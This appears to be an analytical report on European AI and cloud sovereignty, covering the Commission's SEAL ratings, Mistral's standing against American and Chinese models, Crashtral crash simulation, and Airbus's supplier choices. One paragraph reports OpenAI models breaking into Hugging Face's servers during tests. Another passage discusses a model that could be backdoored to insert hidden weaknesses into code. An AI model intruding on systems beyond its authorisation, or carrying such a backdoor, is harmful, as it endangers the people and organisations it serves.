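Under the European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance*, a provider's overall level is its lowest level on any objective. The provider with 85 percent would therefore fail if its supply chain reached only SEAL-1, because the minimum for this purchase was SEAL-2. The rule is sensible because good environmental reporting can't make up for someone abroad being able to shut the service down.

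In *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), the European Commission encourages private organisations to use the framework as well, but its weights are less suitable for general use. Legal exposure counts for only 10 percent because the Commission's purchasing procedure already contained legal safeguards. A manufacturer without those safeguards should give legal exposure more weight.

According to the guidance, no provider can realistically reach SEAL-4 today because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware. The Commission suggests relaxing this top level, at least temporarily, to distinguish better between providers, especially in how exposed they are to hostile takeovers. It also found that checking bidders' declarations about themselves took considerable effort.

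### The €180 million award

On 17 April 2026, the Commission chose four groups of providers under this framework. The contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, according to European Interest's *European providers win €180 million tender for sovereign cloud solutions*. Three groups reached SEAL-3: Post Telecom of Luxembourg with the French companies OVHcloud and CleverCloud; the German company STACKIT; and Scaleway, which Airbus later chose for sensitive work.

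The fourth group, led by the Belgian company Proximus, reached only SEAL-2. It uses services from S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, and runs them on Google technology that only EU companies operate. Mistral is also a member. Its partners' use of Google technology probably explains the lower level, so SEAL-2 isn't a rating of Mistral's own cloud.

webhosting.today (2026) picked out Google's involvement in its headline, and it does look odd in a purchase meant to strengthen European independence. The European Commission defended the result, writing that foreign technology under strict conditions "can meet the minimum level of sovereignty required". It also said that no third party outside the EU could block the winning providers.

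The later guidance describes SEAL-2's guarantee more carefully. If the foreign supplier cuts ties, the service continues, but without updates or security fixes. A hospital could manage like that for a few weeks, but after a year the unfixed vulnerabilities would be a serious danger. SEAL-2 therefore gives customers time to move elsewhere, and much more time than Anthropic's customers had in June.

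### Applying the framework to three arrangements

The Commission has not rated Mistral's products in this way. It designed the framework for cloud services, so the criteria don't fit an on-premises model well, but they still help to show where the differences are.

| Criterion | Mistral on the customer's servers | Mistral's own cloud in Europe | American model in a European region |
|---|---|---|---|
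| Legal exposure | Mainly the customer's own | A French company with business in the US | The provider is under US jurisdiction |
| Data | The customer holds the data, keys and logs | Processing in Europe, with limited transfers elsewhere | Stored in Europe, under American control |
| Daily operation | The customer's staff | Mistral, in buildings that other companies run | The American provider |
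| If the supplier withdraws | The installed version keeps running | The service stops | The service stops |
| Processors | Mostly American | Nvidia | Mostly American |

Mistral's models do best on data and operation when they run on the customer's servers. This setup might meet the conditions for SEAL-3, which requires European-designed AI and services that mostly come from the EU. Imported processors evidently don't rule this out, since three cloud providers reached SEAL-3 in a market that depends on such processors. The customer would also have to show that its own staff could keep the system secure.

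Mistral's own cloud is harder to rate on the SEAL scale. SEAL-3 requires complete insulation from foreign law, which a company with American customers may struggle to prove. The framework also calls for data to remain strictly within Europe, but Mistral AI says that even when a customer selects Europe, it makes "limited, safeguarded transfers" to subcontractors that may be elsewhere. A company with military secrets would need to know which data these transfers contain and who receives them, though one using the service to translate brochures could probably ignore them.

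An American provider's model hosted in a European region would probably not reach SEAL-2. That level requires the service to be able to keep running after a break with the foreign supplier and to have only limited exposure to export controls. Anthropic's two models on AWS met neither condition in June, even in European regions. S3NS shows that American technology can reach a higher level if a European company operates it and can keep it running on its own.

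### Is sovereignty that rests on Nvidia hollow?

Critics can accept all this and still object that Mistral has merely moved its dependence down the AI stack. ActuIA made the point mildly, saying that Mistral's data centres reduce its reliance on other companies' clouds but that Nvidia's processors remain central to the system. A harsher critic would add that Washington no longer needs to switch off a European model if it can stop the supply of chips to train the next one.

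The usual reply is that processors keep working after delivery, so an export ban would not stop the 13,800 at Bruyères-le-Châtel or any that Airbus has installed. Nvidia also doesn't receive the questions people put to a model running on its chips, so buying them doesn't expose a customer's secrets the way sending requests to an American provider does. The reply depends on the chips having no hidden means of remote control. Buyers can't easily check this themselves, but an air gap would block any signal from outside.

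The time this gives a customer depends on its plans. Processors of this kind typically stay in use for around five years, about as long as Airbus's agreement with Mistral, but they break down and their software needs fixes. A stock of spares could keep an old AI model running for years, which would suit document drafting better than cyber defence.

Mistral is more exposed than its customers. About 95 percent of its planned gigawatt of capacity lies beyond the two French sites, and it doesn't expect to use the processors planned for Sweden until 2027. If the US government restricted chip exports next year, Mistral could keep its present machines running but would have to give up most of its expansion. Europe could respond by banning sales of ASML's machines, which the most advanced chip factories rely on, but that would hurt ASML, Mistral's main shareholder.

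The criticism that Mistral's sovereignty is hollow is most convincing on economic grounds. Mistral keeps the model, software and engineering work in Europe, but it sends a large share of its investment to Nvidia, the kind of loss Mensch warned French deputies about. If digital sovereignty means making key technologies at home, Europe lacks it in processors, even when the American chips are in a French data centre.

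Airbus is more narrowly concerned with secrecy and continuity, and a model on its own servers protects both for as long as the hardware lasts. That protection is real but temporary, and Lacroix's phrase about "getting control where we can" describes it fairly. BMW may depend even less on the supply of advanced chips, because a crash model can be very small. A shortage of Nvidia's best processors would mainly delay training a successor.

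## Could the buyers have had the same control with another model, and what does choosing Mistral cost?

Airbus could have kept its secrets and avoided a remote cut-off with several other models, some of them more capable than Mistral's. It would have struggled to find another supplier that would let it influence future products and that European defence ministries would accept. For BMW, a language model's ranking matters much less than crash data, which BMW already owns.

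### The case for a Chinese model

A company that runs a model on its own servers gets most of its protection from holding the weights, and the weights don't have to be European. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and the strongest is Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its developer, the Beijing company Moonshot AI, published the weights on 5 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

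Western engineers have already turned to a Chinese model in an emergency. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during tests. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, reported that Hugging Face's team first tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Airbus wants to use AI for similar cyber investigations.

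The case was at least as good when Airbus and BMW made their agreements in May. A month earlier, Forbes' *How France's Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire* (2026) cited a popular benchmark on which Mistral's best model would lose to a version of Claude released nine months before it. Mistral's model also trailed open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is harder to run than Mistral's models, though. Its 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, according to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report for the Chinese site IT Home. That is nearly three times as much as Mistral Large 4 needs. Kimi also uses about 104 billion weights for each piece of text, twice as many as Large 4, so it needs roughly twice the computation. And Moonshot publishes it under its own licence, which a large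 company's lawyers would have to study first.

### Why Airbus might still refuse

Mistral and its investors have made many of the public arguments against Chinese models. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that someone could adjust a model to leak secrets from a company's systems. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg of the investment firm General Catalyst, which owns part of Mistral, told Forbes that depending on Chinese models is too risky for serious Western companies.

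They have an obvious interest in saying so, but the danger is real in principle. Nobody can work out what a model will do in every situation by reading a trillion weights. An air gap stops a model from sending secrets out, but it wouldn't stop a coding assistant from writing a subtle weakness into military software whenever it detected a certain kind of project. Some models also come with code that users run to load them. One set of loading instructions for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* switches on the "trust_remote_code" setting, which allows such code to run. Airbus could at least inspect this code, which is far easier than inspecting the weights.

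Airbus takes these risks with any model it didn't train, including Mistral's. But it can ask Mistral's researchers how they trained the model, and sue Mistral in a French court if their answers are misleading. Either would be much harder with Moonshot.

Stock's other argument, that Chinese models may become subject to export controls, is weaker because controls would affect future versions but not copies that companies had already downloaded. Stock himself told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access", which would apply to Kimi as well as Large 4.

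Airbus probably couldn't use a model from a company under Chinese jurisdiction for its military work, because few European defence ministries are likely to let one handle secret information. This objection is much weaker for civil work such as maintenance manuals.

Airbus also wanted help from Mistral's engineers, but it could have had that help without using Mistral's models. Forbes reported that the engineers will work with any open-weight model, although Mensch said customers often prefer Mistral's because "they just have more confidence in how they run". Stuart Riley, HSBC's chief information officer, said that the bank uses several AI models and that Mistral is valuable for tasks with sensitive data.

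Influence over the roadmap is harder to replace. Anyone can download Kimi's weights, but a European defence manufacturer is unlikely to get a say in what Moonshot builds next.

### American products with European controls

American companies publish weights too. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored the same as the preview version of Large 4 on an independent index, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026). Forbes also mentions open-weight models from OpenAI and Nvidia. Airbus could run any of these on its own servers in Toulouse, and the US government couldn't remotely disable them.

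The hyperscalers have also designed products for worried European customers. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from the rest of AWS, staff living in the EU operate it, and AWS designed it to keep running if cut off from the outside world. But Amazon owns it, so an American court might still order Amazon to produce data from it. A separate cloud also wouldn't exempt an American model from an export order like the one in June.

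Microsoft offers several degrees of separation. Customers of its ordinary European data centres can have European staff supervise access to their systems. Customers can also run Microsoft's cloud software on their own machines, with or without an internet connection. In France, Bleu, a joint company of Orange and Capgemini, operates Microsoft's software, and SAP's subsidiary Delos does the same in Germany. The disconnected version keeps data secret about as well as other on-premises systems do, but customers still need Microsoft's updates.

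Google competes most directly with Mistral's offer to Airbus. Since 2025 it has sold its Gemini models on air-gapped servers at the customer's site, where Google can neither read the questions nor switch the machines off remotely. But Google doesn't publish Gemini's weights, so customers have less freedom to inspect and retrain the model. The US government could also stop Google from delivering updates and repairs.

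| Arrangement | Secrecy | Continuity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral on the customer's servers | Strong | The installed copy keeps running, within the licence | Customer can adapt it; Airbus also has a say in the roadmap |
| Chinese open-weight model on the customer's servers | Strong if air-gapped | The installed copy keeps running | Customer can adapt it, but has little recourse against the developer |
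| American open-weight model on the customer's servers | Strong | The installed copy keeps running | Customer can adapt it |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | US law may still reach Amazon | Built to survive disconnection, but export orders can cover American models | Depends on the model |
| Microsoft software, disconnected | Strong | Keeps running, but a break would stop updates | Depends on the model |
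| Google's air-gapped Gemini | Strong | Keeps running, but a break would stop updates | Limited, because the weights are closed |

Gemini and Kimi can both run behind Airbus's own firewall, so Großwald's defence of Airbus's choice is too simple. Großwald argued that, for military work, a European model behind the firewall is preferable to a better one that can't run there. Airbus's better reasons are the roadmap, the contract with a European company and the prospect of updates that don't depend on permission from Washington or Beijing.

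### How far behind is Mistral?

Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing company, combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. Knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter of the score. In the version of 27 October, 60 percent of the index is based on private questions or answers, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tests.

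| Model | Developer | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, US | Closed | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google, US | Closed | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | Published in November | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 36 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | Published | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | Published | 32 |
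| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | Published | 26 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, US | Published | 25 |

*Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports Large 4's score for the finished model on a slightly revised version of the index. The score is 32 points below the leader's, 20 below Kimi's, and lower even than that of Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

The preview of Large 4 had scored 38 on the previous index. Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that this already put it behind models from four Chinese companies, though ahead of every other model from outside the United States and China. On the new index it fell to 25. Le Fil IA reported that twelve models with published or promised weights lost between 12 and 16 points, while Opus 5.5 stayed at 58. The developers of those twelve models may have tuned them to the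 older public tests, or the new tests may require skills the models lack.

Stock called Large 4 "the best open-weight model on cyber in particular and coding". The coding claim was defensible for about a week. Mistral AI reported that Large 4 scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point more than GLM-5.3, but Artificial Analysis had measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67 percent, and that model became open-weight seven days later. The cyber claim conflicts with Mistral's own chart of an independent cybersecurity index, where Large 4 scores 51 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 57 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro 56. Mistral also published blind comparisons of code, in which human graders preferred Large 4 to three Chinese models but chose Opus 5.5 over it 78 percent of the time.

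Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels research institute, told WIRED that Mistral's performance "has not been spectacular". He attributed the company's favourable position to the EU's wish for technological sovereignty and to American hostility.

How much Airbus loses depends on the task. No test in the index covers aircraft documentation, and human experts will check the drafts, so a weaker model may mainly mean more corrections. The gap is more worrying in cyber defence, where the attacker may have a better model. But Hugging Face found that a stronger model doesn't help if it refuses the work.

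### What the models cost

Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4, according to Maier. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost $0.70 + (0.2 × $2.10) = $1.12.

Artificial Analysis also publishes the average cost of completing one task in its index. Opus 5.5 costs $10.04 per task at its highest setting and GPT-6 Astra costs $6.24, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which scores 55, costs $1.27. Opus at its lowest setting scores 35 and costs $0.98. A buyer who cares only about performance for the price can therefore get a higher score than Large 4's for about a dollar a task.

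Large 4 can be expensive to run even though its price per token looks low, because it may use many tokens. Nolan reported that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called running costs its biggest flaw. Mistral says the finished version generates 30 percent fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench, which should narrow the difference.

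These prices are for remote services. To run models on its own servers, Airbus pays for licences, engineers, processors and electricity. It has not disclosed what the Mistral agreement costs.

### How a conventional crash simulation works

General rankings are of very little use for judging BMW's project, because a crash model predicts how metal moves and most of the index's tests would be meaningless for it.

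Engineers start by dividing a virtual car into a mesh of small pieces, called elements, which meet at points called nodes. The simulation program then repeats four steps:

1. It uses the positions of the nodes to calculate how far each element has stretched, bent or compressed, and how much stress that puts on the material.
2. It adds up the forces on each node, including those from parts that have collided.
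3. It divides each force by the node's mass to get the acceleration, *a = F/m*.
4. It moves everything forward by a tiny time step, Δt. The new velocity is *v + a*Δt, and the new position is the old one plus the new velocity times Δt.

The time step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the errors grow out of control. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so it crosses a 5-millimetre element in a millionth of a second. Simulating a crash that lasts a tenth of a second therefore takes about 100,000 steps. Halving the size of the elements in sheet metal means four times as many elements and twice as many steps, so eight times the work.

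According to Mistral AI, simulating a whole vehicle takes hours on hundreds or thousands of processor cores, and up to 24 hours for the most detailed models.

### How a neural network imitates it

A neural network learns from finished simulations. During training, it predicts where the nodes will be at a given moment, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the prediction and the simulated result. After many examples, the network can estimate the outcome for a new design without calculating all the steps in between.

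According to *Mistral AI Releases Crashtral, a 1.5B Crash Simulation Foundation Model* (Razzaq, 2026), Crashtral groups neighbouring elements into patches of up to 128, which reduces about a million elements to some 10,000 tokens. Other tokens represent welds, bolts and adhesives. The model first predicts how whole parts move, then corrects that prediction for each patch and finally for each node.

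On one pickup truck, the largest version's predictions differed from the simulation by 7.11 millimetres on average, against 8.48 for the best competing design. But on a pickup that was not in its training data, the error was 106.2 millimetres, far too much for judging whether a driver's legs would be safe. After further training on 100 simulations of that vehicle, the error fell to 16.9 millimetres. All the training crashes were head-on impacts with a rigid wall at 56.3 kilometres per hour, so these results do not show how accurate the model is for side impacts.

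Small errors in position can also come with large errors in acceleration, which matters a great deal for injuries. A prediction that wobbles by one millimetre a hundred times a second implies false accelerations of about 40 g, or 40 times the acceleration due to gravity. *Automotive Crash Dynamics Modeling Accelerated with Machine Learning* (2025) describes this weakness in an earlier network, which tracked displacement well but acceleration poorly. Crashtral does better on a related measure, estimating the load on occupants with an average error of 0.56 g in 128 crashes it had not trained on.

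It is also fast. Razzaq reports that it takes nine seconds to compute one moment of a crash on a mesh of 20 million nodes, using a single Nvidia H200 processor. At that rate, fifty moments would take seven and a half minutes, still much less than a day.

Mistral's estimate of the benefit is harder to accept. Johannes Brandstetter, its vice president of AI for engineering, said that crash simulation takes about 30 percent of the time between a car's first design and production, and that AI could cut development from three years to two (Dotson, 2026, *Mistral introduces Crashtral to bring physics AI simulations to automotive engineering*). Thirty percent of three years is less than 11 months, so even eliminating crash simulation wouldn't save a full year.

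BMW has published no accuracy or speed figures for its own model, which may work differently from Crashtral. BMW Group describes a tool that analyses simulation results and finds patterns in them. Such a tool could save engineers time without replacing any simulations.

### Private data and Emmi AI

Researchers have few public crash simulations. *CarCrashNet* (Elrefaie, 2026) includes 825 simulations of whole vehicles, based on models of a Dodge Neon, a Toyota Yaris and a Chevrolet Silverado. Mistral generated about 55,000 simulations from ten public vehicle models. BMW runs thousands every week. At just 2,000 a week, it would match Mistral's total in about half a year, and its simulations would cover its own current designs and many kinds of impact.

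A detailed mesh can reveal a car's design years before the car goes on sale, so carmakers guard such data from competitors, wherever their AI supplier is based.

Mistral gained much of its expertise in this field by buying Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up that Brandstetter co-founded. According to INDUSTRIEMAGAZIN's *Mistral AI*, the purchase brought it knowledge of simulation and engineering, and an office in Linz. That expertise may not transfer easily to Airbus. Brandstetter told Dotson that a model suited to vehicle collisions may not suit aerospace engineering, though the methods for building one could also be used there.

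BMW could probably have built a crash model without Mistral. *Crash Assessment via Mesh-Based Graph Neural Networks and Physics-Aware Attention* (2026) describes research that used the Spanish carmaker SEAT's computers and confidential vehicle model, along with free Nvidia software. With this approach, BMW would have kept the same control over its data, but it would have needed its own specialists to turn research into a tool that engineers use every day.

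What Mistral learns about crashes will also benefit its other customers. Stellantis, a BMW competitor, is already testing Crashtral on its own data, according to *Mistral Unveils Crashtral, a Physics AI That Simulates Car Crashes in Seconds* (Faisal, 2026). Even with the published weights, each carmaker will need its own simulations to make the model accurate for its cars.

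## Did sovereignty decide the choice at Airbus and at BMW?

At Airbus, sovereignty probably decided who would supply AI for the most sensitive work. Guillaume Faury, the chief executive, gave it as one of three reasons for choosing Mistral. Seven weeks after announcing that agreement, Airbus also chose a French cloud company, partly because it offered protection from foreign law. Airbus still buys a lot from American companies for less sensitive work. BMW has not publicly cited sovereignty as a reason, and its engineering reasons are enough to explain why it signed with Mistral.

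Sovereignty decided the choice only if the company would have chosen differently without it. Outsiders can't test that directly, but they can check whether the company acts on sovereignty concerns elsewhere, especially when that takes money or effort. They have much more evidence to check for Airbus than for BMW.

### Faury's three reasons

Faury explained the choice at the Paris Air Forum on 22 June, in the discussion transcribed as *Airbus and Mistral AI*. He first called Mistral's staff "a great team", then said that Mistral's plans matched Airbus's need for industrial AI. By this he meant AI that changes how Airbus designs and builds aircraft and that eventually goes into civil and military products, as opposed to "office AI" that helps employees with daily tasks.

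His third reason was sovereignty, and he tied it to the second. Airbus cares more about who supplies its AI as the AI gets closer to aircraft designs and weapons. He called products, core processes and production "very sovereign topics", and said Airbus had looked for a partner that could meet its sovereignty criteria as well as help with industrial AI.

Faury spoke ten days after the US government's order to Anthropic, while Claude Fable 5 was still switched off for everyone, which was a good moment to praise a European supplier. But Airbus had already mentioned "sovereignty requirements" in its May press release, before the order, so he didn't invent the reason afterwards.

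Faury said there were no productivity gains yet, and that Airbus had tried so many uses of generative AI since ChatGPT arrived that "we put in more money than we gained". It now wanted to concentrate on the uses with the most potential. Airbus therefore committed itself to Mistral for five years without a measured return, which makes a purely financial explanation less likely. The two companies had already worked together for a year or two, by Faury's rather loose estimate, so Airbus had some basis for trusting Mistral's team.

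### How Airbus defines sovereignty

Airbus set out its policy the same month. Airbus' *Building resilience* (2026) divides digital sovereignty into four "pillars":

- **Operational continuity:** keeping the business running without interruptions from outside.
- **Control of data access:** protecting data from extraterritorial laws.
- **Economic sovereignty:** making costs predictable through long-term contracts, and avoiding lock-in to one supplier.
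- **Technological sovereignty:** working with other companies to develop critical components in Europe.

On-premises AI best addresses worries about continuity and data access. Economic sovereignty is harder to achieve, because a long contract like the five-year agreement with Mistral makes costs predictable but also makes it harder to leave.

Airbus described its approach as "pragmatic". It prioritizes sovereign products for military uses and critical intellectual property, and otherwise weighs sovereignty against having the best technology and security. Mistral's self-hosted models are for sensitive information and complement "Airbus' partnership with Google for everyday AI".

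This division of work is the best evidence of why Airbus chose these AI suppliers. Google also sells models that run on air-gapped servers, so Airbus could have asked it to handle the sensitive work too. Instead it added Mistral, whose models score lower on general tests, which it would have had less reason to do if it didn't care about sovereignty. Airbus is buying licences for everything Mistral sells, but it still named Google as its partner for everyday tasks. If it just preferred Mistral's products, it would have less reason to keep Google.

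Airbus also has a political interest in digital sovereignty. Since 2021 it has had a leading role in Gaia-X, a European project for secure data exchange, and in November 2025 it helped found an alliance that lobbies for European cloud and digital services. In May 2026, the month of the Mistral agreement, it joined Mistral, ASML, Ericsson, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in the European Tech Creators, a coalition that calls for policies to help European companies lead in critical sectors.

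These commitments show that Airbus cared about sovereignty before it signed with Mistral. They also give it a reason to talk about sovereignty in public, because a company that sells aircraft to European governments can more easily ask them to buy European if it does so itself. Airbus's purchase of cloud services is better evidence that it cares about sovereignty than its statements are, because moving critical software takes years of work.

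### The "80/20" tender

Airbus announced the cloud tender in December 2025, five months before the Mistral agreement. Catherine Jestin, Airbus's digital chief, told The Register, "I need a sovereign cloud because part of the information is extremely sensitive" (*Airbus to migrate critical apps to a sovereign Euro cloud*). She wanted that information to stay under European control. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the explicit aim was to reduce exposure to American rules such as the CLOUD Act.

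Jestin wasn't sure that any European company could do the job, and doubted that European providers were big enough. She put the odds of finding a solution at "80/20", according to ITdaily's *Airbus to transfer crucial applications to sovereign European cloud*, presumably meaning an 80 percent chance of success. EU providers together held about 13 percent of the EU's cloud infrastructure market, according to a European Parliament report cited by Il Sole 24 Ore.

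Her estimate suggests that Airbus hadn't already picked a supplier before the tender, and that it would only accept a sovereign cloud that worked well enough.

Sovereignty wasn't the only reason to move. ITdaily also reported that software companies such as SAP increasingly develop new functions only for the cloud, which leaves large industrial customers little choice but to move there. That explains why Airbus would move a program from its own machines to a cloud, but not why it would move the first 70 applications, which already run on AWS. Moving those to a different cloud is a lot of work, and the most obvious benefit is protection from American law.

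### More than 150 requirements

On 16 July 2026 Airbus announced it had chosen Scaleway. Scaleway (2026) wrote in its press release that Airbus had assessed several providers on three groups of criteria. The technical criteria covered cloud services, AI and the ability to grow. The operational criteria covered security, continuity and how well the service would work with the clouds Airbus already uses. The legal criteria covered European jurisdiction, data protection and protection from non-European extraterritorial law.

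Jestin told reporters that Airbus had set more than 150 technical and legal requirements. The legal ones included "the much-discussed protection against the kill switch" and protection against extraterritorial laws, Marchandon and Lo Nostro reported for Reuters. Airbus's purchase conditions therefore covered both of the main fears about American suppliers, that they could cut off service or be ordered to disclose data.

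It is less clear how much those conditions counted. In *Airbus Makes Protection from Extraterritorial Law a Scored Criterion*, InfoQ inferred from the press release that Airbus scored each bidder on legal protection. An American company could then, in principle, have made up for a poor legal score with better technology. But Airbus wrote in June that it was looking for clouds that "guarantee total immunity from extra-territorial regulations" for its most sensitive data. That sounds like a minimum requirement, and companies under American jurisdiction could hardly meet it. This reading is more likely, at least for the most sensitive applications.

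"Total immunity" is also hard for any supplier to provide. Scaleway's SEAL-3 rating from the European Commission still allows for marginal foreign control. InfoQ quoted a data compliance specialist, Marie-José P., who argued that trust has to become "verifiable controls". A buyer should check where the logs are, who has access for support, who holds the encryption keys, and which subcontractors are involved. With 150 requirements, Airbus probably checked most of this, but the press release gives only the broad headings.

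### Price, quality and influence

Jestin gave mostly ordinary commercial reasons for Scaleway's win. She credited "a highly compelling technical solution and a very attractive commercial offering", and said the price was competitive with the hyperscalers' public clouds, according to it-daily's *Airbus Moves Critical IT Systems from U.S. Hyperscaler to Europe* (2026).

Her explanation is consistent with a strict legal requirement. If every serious bidder had to be safe from American law, Airbus would have chosen among them on price and quality. But the competitive price makes the tender weaker evidence of how much Airbus values sovereignty. Since Scaleway charges roughly what the hyperscalers do, Airbus didn't have to pay a large premium, and nobody outside the company knows whether it would have. It did accept the cost and risk of the migration. InfoQ noted that moving this kind of software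 tends to run late at any large manufacturer.

A commenter quoted by InfoQ argued that talk of sovereignty hides a more mundane change, in which cloud services are becoming a commodity and smaller providers can compete on cost and support. InfoQ thought both explanations were right, because standard tools have made switching cheaper, which lets customers be choosy about jurisdiction. This seems correct, and it would explain why Airbus acted in 2026 although the CLOUD Act dates from 2018.

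Scaleway also promised to involve Airbus in planning its future products, and Mistral had made a similar promise in May. Airbus evidently wants this from its suppliers, and a smaller company has more reason to agree to it than AWS, which has many other large customers. Part of the appeal of both French companies may therefore be that Airbus is an important customer to them, an advantage that an American start-up of the same size could also have offered.

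Jestin said Mistral's models already run on Scaleway's machines, which would help Airbus "accelerate our AI approach". Airbus had chosen Mistral before it chose Scaleway, so this may have counted in Scaleway's favour. It probably gave Scaleway little advantage over other French bidders, because OVHcloud and Outscale can also run Mistral's models.

Marchandon and Lo Nostro also said that Airbus plans to use Mistral's technology in military applications and certified aviation systems, where it wants European partners to handle intellectual property, research and sensitive data. In those areas, Airbus therefore restricts the supplier's nationality as well as where the model runs.

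### 70 applications out of 900

Airbus will move about 70 critical applications to Scaleway by the end of 2028. The programme could cover up to 900 over five to six years. Some news outlets reported all 900 as a settled plan, but Reuters wrote "potentially", which is safer because the first 70 are only about 8 percent of the total.

The 900 applications include the software Airbus uses to manage its finances and orders, run its factories, deal with customers and track each aircraft's design. Together, they are what Airbus needs to remain a "minimum viable company", according to The Next Web's *Airbus moves critical apps off AWS to a French cloud* (2026). The phrase means the smallest set of systems that would keep the business going in an emergency.

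The Next Web, citing Techzine, put the contract at more than €50 million over up to ten years. Airbus didn't disclose a value in July, and the same figure had appeared in December, before anyone had won the contract. It comes to about €5 million a year, which is very little for a company as large as Airbus. That would be roughly €71,000 a year for each of 70 applications, or less than €6,000 for each of 900, which is far too little to run the main systems of an aircraft factory. So the published figure is probably a minimum, or mainly covers the first 70 applications.

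Airbus is also in no great hurry. Some of its most sensitive applications may stay on AWS for almost two and a half years after the announcement, subject to the American laws it wants to escape. ITPro's *Airbus announces cloud deal with Scaleway in digital sovereignty push* reported that the deal had already been a couple of years in the making. Airbus seems to be preparing for an unlikely but serious loss of access, rather than one it expects next month.

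### What Airbus still buys from American companies

Airbus hasn't tried to remove all American technology. Jestin said the company doesn't intend to give up all non-European products, and added, "We balance our choices based on the criticality of the data." The table shows how Airbus has divided the work.

| Work | Supplier | Supplier's home |
|---|---|---|
| AI for defence, critical intellectual property and certified systems | Mistral | France |
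| Everyday AI | Google | United States |
| First 70 critical applications | AWS now, Scaleway by the end of 2028 | United States, then France |
| Skywise, a platform for aviation data | AWS | United States |
| Technical support for customers | AWS | United States |
| Office software | Microsoft and Google | United States |
| Other business software | Salesforce, Coupa and Workday | United States |
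| New supercomputers for aircraft design | Bull | France |
| Private 5G networks in Toulouse and Hamburg | Ericsson | Sweden |

European companies generally get the design data, the factories and the military work, while American companies get the office tasks and much of the contact with customers. Airbus seems to decide system by system. The list for Scaleway includes customer relationship management software, but Salesforce, which sells such software, remains a supplier.

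Jestin's remark concerns how sensitive the data are, while a "minimum viable company" depends on which systems the business can't do without. The most sensitive data aren't always the most essential. Airbus could build airliners for weeks without a highly secret study for a future fighter aircraft, but the assembly line would stop without the list of parts due at the factory tomorrow, which is hardly secret. Legal protection matters most for the study and continuity matters most for the list. A sovereign cloud can help with both, which may be why Airbus doesn't separate them in public.

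Office software is the weakest point in this arrangement. Engineers discuss designs and send drawings by email, and American authorities can use a warrant to obtain email stored in an American company's cloud. Sorting data by sensitivity only works if employees do it consistently. Airbus may well keep its military staff on separate systems, but its civil engineers also handle confidential information.

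Skywise is harder to classify. Airbus uses it to collect and analyse aviation data, so a cut-off could affect maintenance at many airlines. It also appears to depend on American technology beyond AWS. Margiovanni, an Italian blogger, wrote that the platform uses software from Palantir, an American company that has worked with Airbus since 2015, and that Europe has no equivalent. A personal blog is a weak source for the last claim, but moving the servers to a French company would still leave Skywise dependent on the analysis software.

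None of this contradicts what Airbus has said about sovereignty, because it never promised to give up American suppliers. Reports that described the company as simply moving away from the hyperscalers were too strong.

### From maintenance manuals to cybersecurity

Airbus has reported little about the results of its work with Mistral. According to Dubois in *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, Pooja Narayan, who leads a fast-track AI programme at Airbus, expects progress in maintenance documents and in-flight assistance for pilots. At the Paris Air Forum, the moderator also mentioned help for helicopter pilots and with communication between pilots and control towers, as well as predictive maintenance and more automated factories.

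These uses are not equally sensitive. Pilot assistance would be part of a certified aircraft, where Airbus wants European partners. Maintenance manuals go to airlines all over the world, so the finished text is hardly secret. But the model has to read the underlying design and production data to draft them, and Airbus wants to protect that data.

In November, La Lettre reported that Airbus had extended the cooperation to cybersecurity, and tagged the story with Stormshield, a French cybersecurity company. The May agreement had already listed cyber investigation among its possible defence uses. Airbus has also been buying cybersecurity companies. It acquired Infodas in 2024, and counts its later purchases of Ultra Cyber and Quarkslab as part of its growing "sovereign cybersecurity capabilities". Airbus would probably not have widened the agreement if the first six months had gone badly, but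 that is an inference, and the company has published no savings or error rates.

### The verdict on Airbus

Sovereignty very probably decided Airbus's choice of Mistral for defence, certified systems and critical intellectual property. Airbus cited sovereignty before and after signing, wrote it into a separate purchase, and accepted weaker models for the sensitive work while keeping Google for the rest. It also had few candidates once it wanted a European partner, and it calls Mistral "the leading European developer of large language models".

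Faury's other two reasons, that Airbus liked Mistral's people and wanted help with industrial AI, explain the size of the agreement better than they explain Airbus's choice of supplier. A company that needed only a sovereign model could have bought a licence and installed it, but Airbus signed for five years, with joint teams and a say in Mistral's plans.

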